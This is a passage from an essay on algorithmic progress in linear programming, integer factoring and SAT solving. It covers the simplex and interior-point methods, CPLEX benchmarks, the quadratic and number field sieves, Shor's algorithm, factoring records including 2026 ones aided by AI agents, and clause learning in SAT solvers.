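There was also a Western precedent in the barrier methods that Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick developed in the 1960s. These methods add a penalty that becomes infinite at the boundary. For the diet problem, this means minimizing the cost minus μ times the sum of the logarithms of the four quantities, then gradually reducing μ. The best point is (2, 2) when μ is 0.67, (1.1, 1.1) when μ is 0.092 and (1.01, 1.01) when μ is 0.0099, so it approaches the cheapest corner from inside. Researchers soon recognized the connection with Karmarkar's method, and by about 1990 they had combined the two approaches in the primal-dual barrier algorithms that have dominated interior-point software since.

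Interior-point methods therefore existed before Karmarkar but were little used, like the FFT before 1965. Karmarkar added a much better bound on running time and a convincing reason to try them on large problems.

### The speed claims and the reply from simplex

The *New York Times* put Karmarkar's result on its front page. Karmarkar reported that his algorithm ran about 50 times faster than the simplex method, but AT&T kept the details of its program secret, so outsiders could not repeat the tests. Some early independent versions were slower than good simplex programs.

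A ratio of 50 also means little unless one knows which simplex program Karmarkar's algorithm was compared with. In a 1986 comparison that Bixby describes, the simplex program LINDO on a personal computer was 166 times slower than IBM's simplex program on a mainframe. The mainframe was about 15 times faster than the personal computer, which leaves a factor of about 11 between two programs using the same basic method. A good part of Karmarkar's advantage could therefore have come from comparison with a weak simplex program.

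AT&T tried to sell Karmarkar's algorithm as a system called KORBX, with little success. Around 1991, KORBX lost out to OB1, a barrier program by Irvin Lustig, Roy Marsten and David Shanno, and to simplex programs. The simplex programs had improved at the same time, although many people in the mid-1980s had thought that such software was about as good as it would get.

Robert Bixby did much to prove them wrong. He founded the company behind CPLEX, a solver (a program for optimization problems) first released in 1988, and later co-founded its competitor Gurobi. According to Bixby, CPLEX ran for seven hours on a Cray supercomputer in 1987 without solving an airline's problem of assigning aircraft to routes, which had 6,711 variables. A Cray employee then solved it with OB1 in 20 minutes and advised Bixby to give up on simplex.

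Bixby tried the dual simplex method, which C. E. Lemke had proposed in 1954. Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same best value. The dual of the diet problem sets prices for protein and carbohydrate that maximize the value of the required nutrients, without valuing either food at more than it costs. The best price is 1/3 for each nutrient, so the 3 + 3 required units are worth 2, the same as the cheapest diet's cost. The dual simplex method in effect moves from corner to corner of the dual problem.

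Bixby then added steepest-edge pricing, which measures a move's gain per unit of distance instead of per unit of one variable. This removes the dependence on units that Klee and Minty had exploited, though others have since found problems on which steepest-edge rules also perform badly. On one Hewlett-Packard workstation, the airline problem took 27,765 seconds with primal simplex, 2,440 with dual simplex using Dantzig's rule, 273 with dual simplex using steepest-edge pricing, and 1,400 with a barrier method, a type of interior-point method. Switching to the dual made simplex about 11 times faster, and steepest-edge pricing made it about 9 times faster again, so it ran about five times faster than the barrier method.

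No method is fastest on every problem. The table combines the airline problem with four others reported by Bixby and by Borndörfer and Grötschel. The machines and software differ between rows, so only times within a row are comparable.

| Problem | Variables | Primal simplex | Dual simplex | Interior point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline fleet | 6,711 | 27,765 s | 273 s | 1,400 s |
| Airline crews | 1.3 million | 93 s | 416 s | 26 s |
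| "patrick1" | 2.7 million | 1,900 s | unfinished at 10,009 s | 3,111 s |
| "aflow" | 4.0 million | 6,752 s | unfinished at 10,054 s | 1,938 s |
| "ts.log" | 0.2 million | 31 s | 163 s | unfinished at 10,069 s |

A new method can therefore be valuable even if the old one is faster on many problems, because users can run both and take the first answer.

### How much the software gained

Bixby (2002) measured progress in linear programming since CPLEX 1.0 and updated the results in 2004. From 1988 to 2004, algorithms improved by a factor of 3,300 and machines by a factor of 1,600, for a combined factor of about 5.3 million. On a log scale, algorithms account for 52% of the improvement. The algorithmic factor compares the old primal simplex code with whichever of the three modern methods was fastest on each problem. Bixby concedes that the legitimacy of this comparison is debatable, since a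 user doesn't know in advance which method will be fastest.

A more famous example is a production-planning model with 1.6 million variables. *Big Problems With Big Iron* (2011) quotes the Berlin mathematician Martin Grötschel's account of it from a 2010 report to the US President. Solving the model would have taken 82 years in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. That is a speedup by a factor of 43 million, of which faster processors account for a factor of roughly 1,000.

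Bixby ran old and new versions of CPLEX on the same 2 GHz Pentium 4. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds. The 82-year figure is an estimate, apparently obtained by multiplying the 29.8 days by 1,000 to allow for a slower 1988 computer.

The hardware-adjusted improvement was therefore about 43,500×. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby 2015) identifies the algorithm as Dantzig's primal simplex method. The best-known example of algorithms outpacing hardware thus involves no interior-point method, and it shows how far incremental tuning could take a method from 1947. The example is unusually favorable, with a speedup about 13 times Bixby's average, and Grace thinks Grötschel very likely chose it because the speedup was large.

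Karmarkar's contribution is harder to isolate than Cooley and Tukey's. On the airline fleet problem, an interior-point method was 20 times faster than primal simplex, but tuned dual simplex was 102 times faster. On the airline crew problem, the interior-point method was faster than both. Bixby also credits Karmarkar with reviving interest in simplex methods and says he was partly responsible for some early developments in CPLEX. A log share counts each speedup under the method that produced it, so Karmarkar's share excludes improvements that his competitors made in response to his work.

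### Whole numbers and a backlog of theory

Many practical problems require some quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline flies. These are mixed-integer programs. The standard approach, branch and bound, first ignores this requirement and solves an ordinary linear program. If a variable that must be whole comes out as 3.5, the method creates one subproblem with the variable at most 3 and another with it at least 4, then treats each in the same way. Cutting planes, which are extra constraints that exclude fractional solutions without excluding any whole-number ones, can reduce this branching.

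Bixby tested twelve versions of CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on 1,892 real problems, using identical computers and a limit of 30,000 seconds per run. The average speedups between successive versions multiply to a total of about 29,500×. The log shares below are calculated from these results.

| Step | Speed-up | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 2.1 | 3.1× | 11% |
| CPLEX 3.0 (1994), mature dual simplex | 5.5× | 17% |
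| CPLEX 6.5 (1998), backlog of theory | just over 10× | 22% |
| The other eight versions together | about 170× | 50% |

The largest step came from putting existing theory into code. Ralph Gomory had published cutting-plane algorithms in the late 1950s. In 1983 and 1987, researchers modified commercial solvers and used cutting planes and related techniques to solve real problems that had seemed intractable, but the solvers on sale barely changed. For CPLEX 6.5, Bixby's team tried to include as many of the accumulated ideas as possible. CPLEX 5.0 had examined 489,870 subproblems to solve one supply-chain model. CPLEX 11, which included these ideas and later additions, generated 215 cutting planes for the same model and examined 12 subproblems.

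Bixby's statement that "virtually none" of the theory had reached commercial codes before 1998 may be too strong. The 1994 article *The Age of Optimization* already credited preprocessing and polyhedral theory (the basis of many cutting planes) with at least a tenfold improvement, and described such algorithmic advances as part of inexpensive commercial software. The article is still consistent with a long delay between publication and general use.

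Bixby blames this delay on the success of the 1970s solvers, whose dominance led to stagnation. Slow linear programming may also have contributed, because cutting planes require solving a modified linear program repeatedly. Dual simplex is well suited to this, and it matured in CPLEX only four years before the 1998 step. Small problem sizes, the main reason for the FFT's neglect, don't explain the delay well.

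Even the tenfold step equaled only roughly four years of progress at CPLEX's average improvement of about 90% a year, well short of AI Impacts' ten-year mark for a large surprise. Later progress had no comparable peak. Gurobi 1.0 started in 2009 at about the level of CPLEX 11, and Bixby gives its next six steps as 2.4×, 2.2×, 1.3×, 2.0×, 2.2× and 1.4×. These brought the total improvement since 1991 to a factor of more than 1.1 million by 2015. Bixby calculated that the 2015 software on a 1991 computer would beat the 1991 software on a 2015 computer by a factor of about 400.

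Bixby was a developer measuring his own products. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Koch, Berthold and colleagues found a slower pace. Over about two decades, algorithms became nine times faster for linear programs and about 50 times faster for mixed-integer programs, while hardware became about 20 times faster. On a logarithmic scale, software therefore accounts for 42% of the combined speedup for linear programs and 57% for mixed-integer programs. Software speed rose by about 12% a year for linear programs and a little over 20% for mixed-integer programs, compared with 66% and 80% in Bixby's longer records.

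The two sets of results are closer than they seem. Koch and colleagues warn that their averages have a very high variance and considerably underestimate algorithmic progress on problems that have only recently become solvable. Bixby also reports a slowdown for linear programs, with no significant algorithmic improvement from 2004 to about 2015 and a gain of about 3× on large models over the next seven years.

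### First-order methods on graphics processors

Hardware has affected how the methods compare as well as how fast each one runs. Simplex steps depend on one another, so the method gains little from extra processor cores. Interior-point methods spend most of their time on matrix calculations that many cores can share, and Koch, in slides also titled *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, notes that they benefit much more from newer hardware. In the 1990s, CPLEX and the computer maker Silicon Graphics built a barrier solver about 40 times faster than IBM's. Bixby attributes 3–4× to a newer machine, 4–5× to eight parallel processors and 3–4× to a better order of calculation, so about a third of the gain on a log scale came from the algorithm.

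PDLP, which researchers at Google introduced in 2021, is a first-order method, so it avoids solving systems of equations and mostly multiplies the table of constraints by lists of numbers. Graphics processors do this very quickly because they can carry out thousands of multiplications at once.

In the diet problem, PDLP's basic iteration tracks both food amounts and nutrient prices. It increases the amount of a food whose nutrients are worth more than the food costs, and raises the price of a nutrient in short supply. If everything starts at zero and each adjustment is 0.3 times the imbalance, the amount of each food goes 0, 0.51, 1.00, 1.09, 1.04. The amounts quickly get close to the correct answer of 1, then oscillate around it. PDLP adds rescaling, adaptive step sizes and restarts from averaged points to reduce the oscillation. The basic iteration was already well known in image processing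 by 2011, so PDLP also combines a latent idea with tuning.

Versions of PDLP for graphics processors followed in 2023, and by 2026 commercial solvers, including Gurobi, offered the method. It works best on very large problems for which an approximate answer is enough. Simplex and interior-point methods are usually still better for small problems or when the user needs many correct digits. Branch and bound needs a solution at a corner of the feasible region so that simplex can restart quickly after each small change to the problem. PDLP, like interior-point methods, generally needs an additional procedure to find such a solution.

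In tests that Borndörfer and Grötschel report, an interior-point method took 103 hours on 32 processor threads to solve zib03, a model with 29 million variables. Neither simplex method had finished after 300 hours. In 2023, the developers of cuPDLP-C, a version of PDLP for graphics processors, reported solving the model in well under an hour. But they used a processor more than a decade newer and accepted a less accurate answer, so the speedup can't be credited to better algorithms alone.

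If even a tenfold speedup remained after correcting for hardware and accuracy, it would equal about 20 years of progress in linear programming at the rate Koch and colleagues measured. This would count as a jump on problems of that size, partly because the field had slowed down. At the rate of 1988 to 2004, the same gain would have taken less than five years. There is so far no sign of a jump on the small and medium-sized problems that existing solvers finish in seconds.

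## Factoring large numbers: from the quadratic sieve to the number field sieve

Factoring a whole number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. The problem gained practical importance in 1977, when Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised RSA, an encryption scheme that anyone could break by factoring a large public number. Their company later published challenge numbers, each the product of two secret primes, which became the standard targets for record attempts. In the 1990s, record setters switched from the quadratic sieve to the number field sieve, for which the work grows much more slowly as numbers get longer, but the switch barely shows in the records.

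### From a difference of squares to a sieve

In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a school contest that allowed five minutes to factor 8,051. The trick is to notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Fermat used this method, but it is quick only when the two factors are close together.

In the 1920s, Maurice Kraitchik relaxed the requirement by noting that, to factor n, it is enough to find u and v such that u² − v² is a multiple of n. Then n divides (u − v)(u + v), and unless n divides u − v or u + v, it shares a nontrivial factor with each. Euclid's algorithm finds that factor very quickly.

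For n = 2,041, one computes x² − 2,041 for x = 46, 47, 48 and so on. The first six results are 75, 168, 263, 360, 459 and 560. None is a square, but four have no prime factor above 7:

| x | x² − 2,041 | Prime factors | Primes with an odd exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 75 | 3 × 5² | 3 |
| 47 | 168 | 2³ × 3 × 7 | 2, 3, 7 |
| 49 | 360 | 2³ × 3² × 5 | 2, 5 |
| 51 | 560 | 2⁴ × 5 × 7 | 5, 7 |

Each prime appears twice in the last column, so the product of the four results is a square, 50,400². Dividing 50,400 by 2,041 leaves a remainder of 1,416, and dividing the product of the four values of x by 2,041 leaves 311. So 1,416² − 311² is a multiple of 2,041. The greatest common divisor of 1,416 − 311 and 2,041 is 13, which gives the factorization 2,041 = 13 × 157.

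A number is smooth if all its prime factors are small. Each smooth result supplies one relation, a row in a table like the one above. If the list of allowed primes has k entries, any k + 1 relations contain a combination whose product is a square, and linear algebra will find it. A longer list makes smooth numbers more common but requires more relations, so the best length balances these two effects.

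John Brillhart and Michael Morrison made this procedure systematic in the 1970s. They took their candidates from the continued fraction of √n, as D. H. Lehmer and R. E. Powers had proposed in 1931, because those numbers stay below 2√n and smaller numbers are more often smooth. The lecture slides *Combinations of congruences* call this the first practical algorithm for factoring large numbers. The 1931 idea had been latent for four decades, until computers were available to run it.

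The continued fraction method spends most of its time on useless candidates, because it has to test each one against the whole list of primes. In 1981, Pomerance realized that Kraitchik's original numbers, though larger, don't need this testing because their divisors follow a regular pattern. For example, 5 divides x² − 2,041 exactly when x ends in 1, 4, 6 or 9, and 11 never divides it. Pomerance's method, the quadratic sieve, therefore lists the values for a long run of consecutive x and, for each prime, goes straight to the ones it divides. With primes up to a million, trial division takes about 78,000 steps per candidate, while the sieve takes fewer than three on average.

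Pomerance had trouble persuading anyone to try the quadratic sieve. Many people who factored large numbers were satisfied with continued fractions and thought that the sieve's larger candidates were too great a handicap. A team at Sandia Laboratories eventually programmed the method on a Cray supercomputer and soon began setting records. Jim Davis, a member of the team, found a way to switch to a new polynomial whenever the values of x² − n grew too large, and Peter Montgomery found a slightly better way. Switching polynomials hardly changed the theoretical running time, but it made the method much more practical.

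### Making the numbers smaller

The quadratic sieve's candidates have at least half as many digits as n. The slides *Sieve-based factoring* identify this as the essential limit on the method's speed. A faster method would have to sieve smaller numbers, and nobody knew how to get these from quadratic polynomials.

John Pollard circulated a solution in 1988 for numbers close to a power, such as the ninth Fermat number, F₉ = 2⁵¹² + 1. Eight times F₉ is 2⁵¹⁵ + 8, or m⁵ + 8 with m = 2¹⁰³. Let α be a complex number with α⁵ = −8. Because m⁵ and −8 differ by a multiple of F₉, replacing α with m in any equation built from powers of α and whole numbers gives two sides that also differ by a multiple of F₉.

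The number field sieve uses this substitution as follows:

1. Search for pairs of whole numbers a and b for which a − bm is smooth and a − bα is smooth too. The second condition concerns an ordinary integer called the norm of a − bα, which here is a⁵ + 8b⁵.
2. Use linear algebra to choose a set of pairs for which the product of all the a − bm is a square, v², and the product of all the a − bα is also a square, γ².
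3. Replace α with m in γ to get an integer u. Then u² − v² is a multiple of F₉, and the rest is as in Kraitchik's method.

Each pair has to produce two smooth numbers instead of one, but the numbers are much smaller. If a and b go up to a million, a − bm has at most 38 digits and the norm at most 31. The quadratic sieve would have needed smooth numbers of about 74 digits or more, even after dividing out the known seven-digit factor of F₉. Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and Mark Manasse finished the factorization in the spring of 1990.

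Most numbers aren't close to a power, but one can write any n in base m and use its digits as the coefficients of a polynomial. In base 12, 2,041 is 1221, which gives x³ + 2x² + 2x + 1. This polynomial happens to factor as (x + 1)(x² + x + 1), and setting x to 12 gives 2,041 = 13 × 157. The polynomial for a large number almost never factors, so one has to sieve.

A harder problem was that a product can look like a square without being one. The number −9 is an example, since its only prime factor, 3, has an even exponent. Adleman suggested also checking remainders. When divided by 7, squares leave only remainders of 0, 1, 2 or 4, while −9 leaves 5, so it can't be a square. Adding some such checks to the linear algebra makes a false square very unlikely. Joe Buhler, Hendrik Lenstra and Pomerance had worked out the general method by 1990, and Adleman's idea removed most of the remaining obstacles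 to making it competitive. Adleman, like most others at the time, still considered the method speculative.

### The two running times

If the candidates are about size X, these methods take about exp(√(2 ln X ln ln X)) steps. In the quadratic sieve, ln X is about half of ln n, so the exponent grows roughly as the square root of ln n. In the number field sieve, ln X grows roughly as (ln n)^(2/3), so the exponent grows roughly as (ln n)^(1/3).

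Researchers write such running times in L-notation:

Lₙ(a, c) = exp(c (ln n)ᵃ (ln ln n)¹⁻ᵃ)

A running time of Lₙ(a, c) grows exponentially with the number of digits if a is 1 and polynomially if a is 0. The continued fraction method takes about Lₙ(1/2, 1.414) steps, the quadratic sieve Lₙ(1/2, 1) and the number field sieve Lₙ(1/3, 1.923). These running times are conjectured, on the assumption that the candidates are smooth as often as random numbers of the same size.

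The formulas also omit lower-order terms. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020) warn in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* that the omitted correction is in the exponent, where it can easily hide a substantial speedup or slowdown. This comparison ignores it and is therefore only illustrative. For a 130-digit number, ln n is 299.3 and ln ln n is 5.70. The exponent is then √(299.3 × 5.70), or 41.3, for the quadratic sieve, and 1.923 × 299.3^(1/3) × 5.70^(2/3), or 41.1, for the number field sieve. The times differ by a factor of about 1.3.

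| Digits | Number field sieve compared with quadratic sieve |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3× slower |
| 130 | about equal (1.3× faster) |
| 155 | 4× faster |
| 200 | 30× faster |
| 250 | 270× faster |
| 617 (RSA-2048, a common key size) | about 800 million× faster |

These formulas put the crossover size at about 124 digits. That fits what Pomerance heard from practitioners, who agreed that the quadratic sieve was better below 100 digits and the number field sieve above 130. In between, the better choice depended on programming details and on the computer, particularly its memory. The formulas are less accurate about the size of the advantage. Pomerance reports that the number field sieve factored the 130-digit challenge number in about 15% of the time the quadratic sieve would have taken, which makes it almost seven times as fast, while the formulas predict a factor of only 1.3.

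### A bend in the record

The table gives selected records. The early ones are from Pomerance, and those since 2005 are from LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records*. The 1980 figure is the size people could routinely factor rather than an individual record.

| Date | Digits | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 50 | Continued fractions |
| 1990 | 116 | Quadratic sieve |
| 1994 | 129 | Quadratic sieve |
| April 1996 | 130 | Number field sieve |
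| May 2005 | 200 | Number field sieve |
| December 2009 | 232 | Number field sieve |
| December 2019 | 240 | Number field sieve |
| February 2020 | 250 | Number field sieve |

The record rose by one digit when the number field sieve replaced the quadratic sieve. According to the formula, adding ten digits at this size multiplies the quadratic sieve's work by about 6.7. The new method's sevenfold saving was worth about ten digits, or less than two years of progress at the 5.5 digits a year that Grace found over two decades. The 1996 team used the saving to run fewer computers than the 1994 team for about as long, rather than to attempt a much larger number.

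The number field sieve sped up the record's growth more than it produced a sudden jump. At 130 digits, ten times as much computing adds about 12 digits with the quadratic sieve and 16 with the number field sieve. At 250 digits, it adds 16 and 24. The number field sieve's lead therefore grows slowly beyond the size at which the two methods need equal computing. With the computing that the number field sieve needs for 250 digits, the quadratic sieve would have reached about 211. This 39-digit difference would have equaled seven years of progress if it had appeared all at once in 1996, but it accumulated over 24 years.

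The largest steps in the record came later, with no change of method. AI Impacts' *Progress in general purpose factoring*, which revises Grace's figures, gives a rate of about 6 digits a year from 1988 to 2009. The step from 200 to 232 digits equalled just over five years of progress at that rate and took more than four and a half years, so it came less than a year ahead of the trend.

Grace considered it unclear how much of the progress came from faster computers, since the computing used for records had grown about ten-thousandfold. But the formulas allow a rough estimate for 1990 to 2009, when the record doubled from 116 to 232 digits. With the quadratic sieve, factoring a 232-digit number would have taken about 240 million times as much work as factoring a 116-digit one. If computing grew ten-thousandfold, better methods and software must have saved a factor of about 24,000. The number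 field sieve's calculated advantage at 232 digits is about 120×, which leaves 200× for tuning. On a logarithmic scale, the new method therefore accounts for 48% of the savings from methods and software.

Increasing the new method's advantage to match the measured result at 130 digits raises its share to 64%. The growth in computing is also uncertain, because the data mix two units that aren't directly comparable. A tenfold error in that growth could move the first estimate as low as 39% or as high as 62%. Tuning probably contributed a large part of the gain, but the data can't show whether it contributed more than the new method.

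### Better parameters and newer machines

After 2009, the record's growth slowed to about 1.8 digits a year. One likely reason is that teams stopped increasing their computing as much from one record to the next. The 232-digit record took almost 2,000 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year), and the 250-digit record took about 2,700 on newer processors.

Boudot and colleagues used 953 core-years to factor the 240-digit number RSA-240. Of these, 794 went to collecting relations, 83 to linear algebra and 76 to finding a good pair of polynomials. RSA-250 then took 2.8 times as many core-years, close to the 2.6 that the simplified formula predicts. The formula is much more reliable for comparing numbers of similar size under one method than for comparing two methods.

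The team wanted to know how much of its achievement was due to hardware. It thought that a comparison with the 232-digit factorization of ten years earlier would mean little, so it used a related problem, the discrete logarithm, which is to find the power to which a given number must be raised to leave a given remainder when divided by a prime. The number field sieve solves this problem too, and the team had also set a 240-digit record for it. The previous record, for a 232-digit prime, had needed about 4,000 core-years to collect relations. On identical processors, the new code and parameters would have needed about 3,100 core-years for the 240-digit problem, which should be 2.25 times harder. They were therefore about 2.9 times as efficient on the same hardware, and all of that gain came from tuning.

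Boudot and colleagues credit careful choice of parameters and some "folklore ideas" that specialists had known for years, such as testing many numbers for smoothness in one batch. To choose parameters, they ran the sieve briefly, used the results to generate fake relations, and simulated the rest of the calculation at reduced scale. For RSA-240, a simulation at one-hundredth scale predicted the size of the final linear algebra problem to within 17%. They give no equivalent of the 2.9× figure for factoring, and one of their most useful techniques applied only to the discrete logarithm.

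Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 260-digit RSA-260 in September 2026. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the RSA-250 team, told Scientific American that factoring RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computing as RSA-250 (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*). According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu used the number field sieve and adapted the RSA-250 team's open-source software to run on graphics processors, with help from AI coding agents. The calculation took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000. Lu estimates that sieving became about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known practice, but this figure reflects both newer hardware and better code.

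The same month, Steve Weis of Anthropic factored a 270-digit (896-bit) challenge number using the AI model Claude and up to 2,048 graphics processors, as Freedom Bunker reports in *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026). Together, the two results raised the record by 20 digits in six and a half years. At the slow rate of the 2010s, that increase would have taken about 11 years, so the discontinuity is under five years, short of AI Impacts' ten-year mark.

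The quadratic sieve is also still improving. In *cuda-mpqs*, Heinrichs and Januszewski describe a version for graphics processors that factored a 155-digit challenge number in July 2026. The number field sieve had done this in 1999.

In November 2026, rumors spread that an AI company had found a polynomial-time factoring algorithm for ordinary computers. No company has published one. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026), found that the paper at the center of the speculation did not concern RSA. Google Research also published factoring results that month, but the Russian-language article *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) explains that they concern subexponential algorithms, the class that includes both sieves, and do not break RSA.

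### Shor's algorithm

A polynomial-time method for quantum computers has existed on paper since 1994, when the mathematician Peter Shor published it. Like the sieves, it looks for two squares that differ by a multiple of n, but it finds them from a repeating pattern. When successive powers of 3 are divided by 2,041, the remainders start 3, 9, 27 and return to 1 at the 78th power. The remainder for 3³⁹ is 313. Since 3⁷⁸ is the square of 3³⁹, the square of 313 must differ from 1² by a multiple of 2,041. The greatest common divisor of 313 − 1 and 2,041 is 13.

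Some starting numbers don't yield a factor. For example, the powers of 2 repeat after 156 steps, but the 78th leaves the same remainder as −1, so one has to try another number. The difficult part is finding the length of the cycle, which can be enormous. A quantum computer can process a combination of many powers at once, and a quantum version of the discrete Fourier transform then extracts the cycle length.

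With ordinary multiplication, the number of steps in Shor's algorithm grows roughly as the cube of the number of digits. Going from a 250-digit number to RSA-2048, which has 617 digits, multiplies the work by about 15. The simplified formula for the number field sieve gives a factor of about 200 billion for the same increase.

A large enough quantum computer is hard to build because quantum bits, or qubits, make frequent errors, so each reliable qubit requires many physical ones. In 2012, researchers estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take about a billion physical qubits. Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå lowered the estimate in 2019 to 20 million qubits running for eight hours, and in 2025 Gidney lowered it to fewer than a million running for less than a week. The 2025 design stores idle qubits more compactly and uses approximate arithmetic that needs fewer qubits.

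The estimate therefore fell about a thousandfold in 13 years through better algorithms and error correction, before anyone had built such a machine. But the last reduction came mostly from running fewer qubits for longer. The 2019 design needs 160 million qubit-hours, and a million qubits running for a full week would use 168 million.

Quantum computers have so far factored almost nothing. In *New RSA number factored*, written on the day Lu announced the RSA-260 result, Cook remarks that they still can't factor 21 "without cheating". If a machine of the size Gidney describes factored RSA-2048, the record would rise from 270 digits to 617, equal to nearly 60 years of progress at the 1988 to 2009 rate. Intermediate records might give little warning, because the number of reliable qubits needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of digits. A machine that could just beat today's record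 would need only two or three times as many qubits to factor RSA-2048.

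## Satisfiability solvers: clause learning and the engineering around it

The breakthrough in Boolean satisfiability was clause learning, which became one component of a larger program. Its value depends on the other components, so the credit is harder to divide than in factoring and linear programming, where the breakthrough was a separate method that people could compare for speed with the old one.

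A satisfiability (SAT) solver looks for true or false values that make a logical formula true, or shows that none exist. SAT solvers are used to find errors in circuit designs, plan, check software and attack ciphers. A solver usually receives the formula as a list of clauses, such as "not b or c". The alternatives in a clause, here "not b" and "c", are called literals, and at least one of them has to be true. Fifty variables have about 10¹⁵ possible settings. Yet Katebi, Sakallah and Marques-Silva (2011), in *Empirical Study of the Anatomy of Modern SAT Solvers*, report that solvers of the time could generally handle several million variables.

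### Learning from a conflict

Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam published an early procedure for SAT in 1960. In 1962, Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland turned it into a backtracking search, which people now call DPLL after all four. DPLL has three parts:

- Decide: guess the value of a variable.
- Propagate: if every literal in a clause but one is false, make the last one true. Repeat until no clause forces anything more.
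- Backtrack: if two clauses force opposite values on one variable, undo the latest guess and try the other value. If both values have failed, go back to the guess before it.

Take this formula, with six variables and six clauses:

1. not b or c
2. not d or e
3. not a or not e or f
4. not a or not e or not f
5. not a or d or f
6. not a or d or not f

Suppose the solver guesses a, b and d in that order and tries "true" first.

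| Level | Guess | Forced assignments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a true | None |
| 2 | b true | c true (clause 1) |
| 3 | d true | e true (clause 2), then f true (clause 3) and f false (clause 4) |

The last row is a conflict. DPLL then tries d false, but clause 5 forces f to be true and clause 6 forces it to be false. DPLL goes back to b, makes it false, and runs into the same two conflicts before it changes a. None of the four conflicts depends on b.

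A clause-learning solver records the reason for each forced assignment in an implication graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its effect. In this example, b points to c, d points to e, and a and e each point to both f and not f. Working backward from the conflict, the solver finds that a and e are enough to cause it. It therefore adds clause 7, "not a or not e", which follows from clauses 3 and 4 and holds for the rest of the search. The clause "not a or not d" would also be correct, but clause 7 is more useful because guesses other than d might also make e true.

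The new clause also determines how far the solver jumps back. Its variables got their values at levels 1 and 3, so the solver returns straight to level 1 and discards the guess about b. With a still true, clause 7 makes e false, clause 2 makes d false, and clauses 5 and 6 conflict over f. This conflict follows from a alone, so the solver learns "not a". With a false, clauses 3 to 6 hold, and making b, c, d and e true satisfies the remaining clauses.

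Clause learning needed two conflicts instead of four. If the solver had guessed 20 unrelated variables like b before reaching d, plain backtracking would have met about 2.1 million conflicts (2²¹), while clause learning would still have met only two. The gain therefore depends heavily on how many such variables the solver guesses first. But plain backtracking would also have needed only two conflicts if it had guessed d straight after a, so a good choice of variables can avoid some of the same conflicts as learning.

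### From GRASP to Chaff

João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced this kind of learning to SAT in 1996 with a solver called GRASP. Roberto Bayardo and Robert Schrag followed in 1997 with a solver that applied "look-back techniques" from constraint satisfaction, a neighboring field where part of the idea already existed.

Every learned clause gives the solver more to check during propagation. In *An Experimental Study of Satisfiability Search Heuristics*, GRASP's creators, Sakallah and Marques-Silva, concluded with Aloul that extra clauses could greatly reduce the search, but that one had to weigh this benefit against the effort of generating them.

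Chaff, a solver published in 2001 by Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues, changed that balance. *Chaff* reported that, for most problems, solvers spend more than 90% of their time on propagation. Many solvers kept a counter for each clause and updated it whenever one of the clause's literals became false. But a clause with 100 literals can't force anything until 99 of them are false, so nearly all of those updates are useless.

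Chaff instead watches two non-false literals in each clause and ignores the others. When a watched literal becomes false, the solver looks for a replacement. If it can't find one, the other watched literal has to be true. The watched literals don't need updating when the solver backtracks. An earlier solver, SATO, also watched two literals, but backtracking in SATO took as much work as assigning variables.

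Chaff also had a new rule for choosing variables, called VSIDS. Each literal has a score that rises when a newly learned clause contains it, and the solver periodically divides all the scores by a constant, so recent conflicts count most. Chaff guesses the literal with the highest score. The scores change only when there is a conflict, whereas the popular older rule, DLIS, counts how often each literal appears in unresolved clauses, which changes with every assignment. Moskewicz and colleagues credit the new rule with a tenfold improvement on all of their most difficult problems.

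Finally, Chaff restarts often, dropping all of its current guesses but keeping the scores and any learned clauses that are still relevant. In the late 1990s, Carla Gomes and others had already found that a search occasionally takes enormously longer than usual, and had suggested randomized restarts as a remedy. Chaff might restart thousands of times on a hard problem, although its creators often got similar results with restarts switched off.

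Together, these changes made clause learning much more effective. Watched literals made it practical to keep many long clauses, the scores used those clauses to direct the search, and restarts let the solver revise its earliest guesses using the clauses it had learned.

On an older set of standard problems, Chaff was about as fast as GRASP and SATO. On hard problems from microprocessor verification, it was up to one or two orders of magnitude faster. It solved all 100 problems in one set within 100 seconds each, while SATO failed to solve 32 of the first 41 before the experimenters stopped the test. Malik, one of Chaff's creators, later described the advances from 2001 onward as concentrating the search on one small region at a time, with an "added focus on efficient implementation".

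### Later additions

Most later improvements kept this design. The solver Glucose scores each learned clause by the number of different decision levels among its literals and preferentially keeps those with low scores. In the example, "not a or not e" scores 2 because a and e got their values at levels 1 and 3.

Preprocessing simplifies the formula before the search. One technique removes a variable by combining the clauses that contain it. Removing f from the example replaces clauses 3 to 6 with "not a or not e" and "not a or d". The solver learned the first of these from its first conflict, so preprocessing and learning sometimes produce the same clause.

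From 2009, solvers also began to simplify the formula during the search. *Clause vivification*, for example, tries to shorten a clause by assuming that its literals are false one at a time and propagating the consequences. *Clause Vivification by Unit Propagation in CDCL SAT Solvers* (2018) notes that in the 2017 competition, CaDiCaL, which had a limited form of vivification, solved 31 more of the 350 main problems than Lingeling, which had none. Lingeling is an earlier solver by the same programmer, but the two differ in other ways too, so vivification may account for only some of those 31.

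### Removing one component at a time

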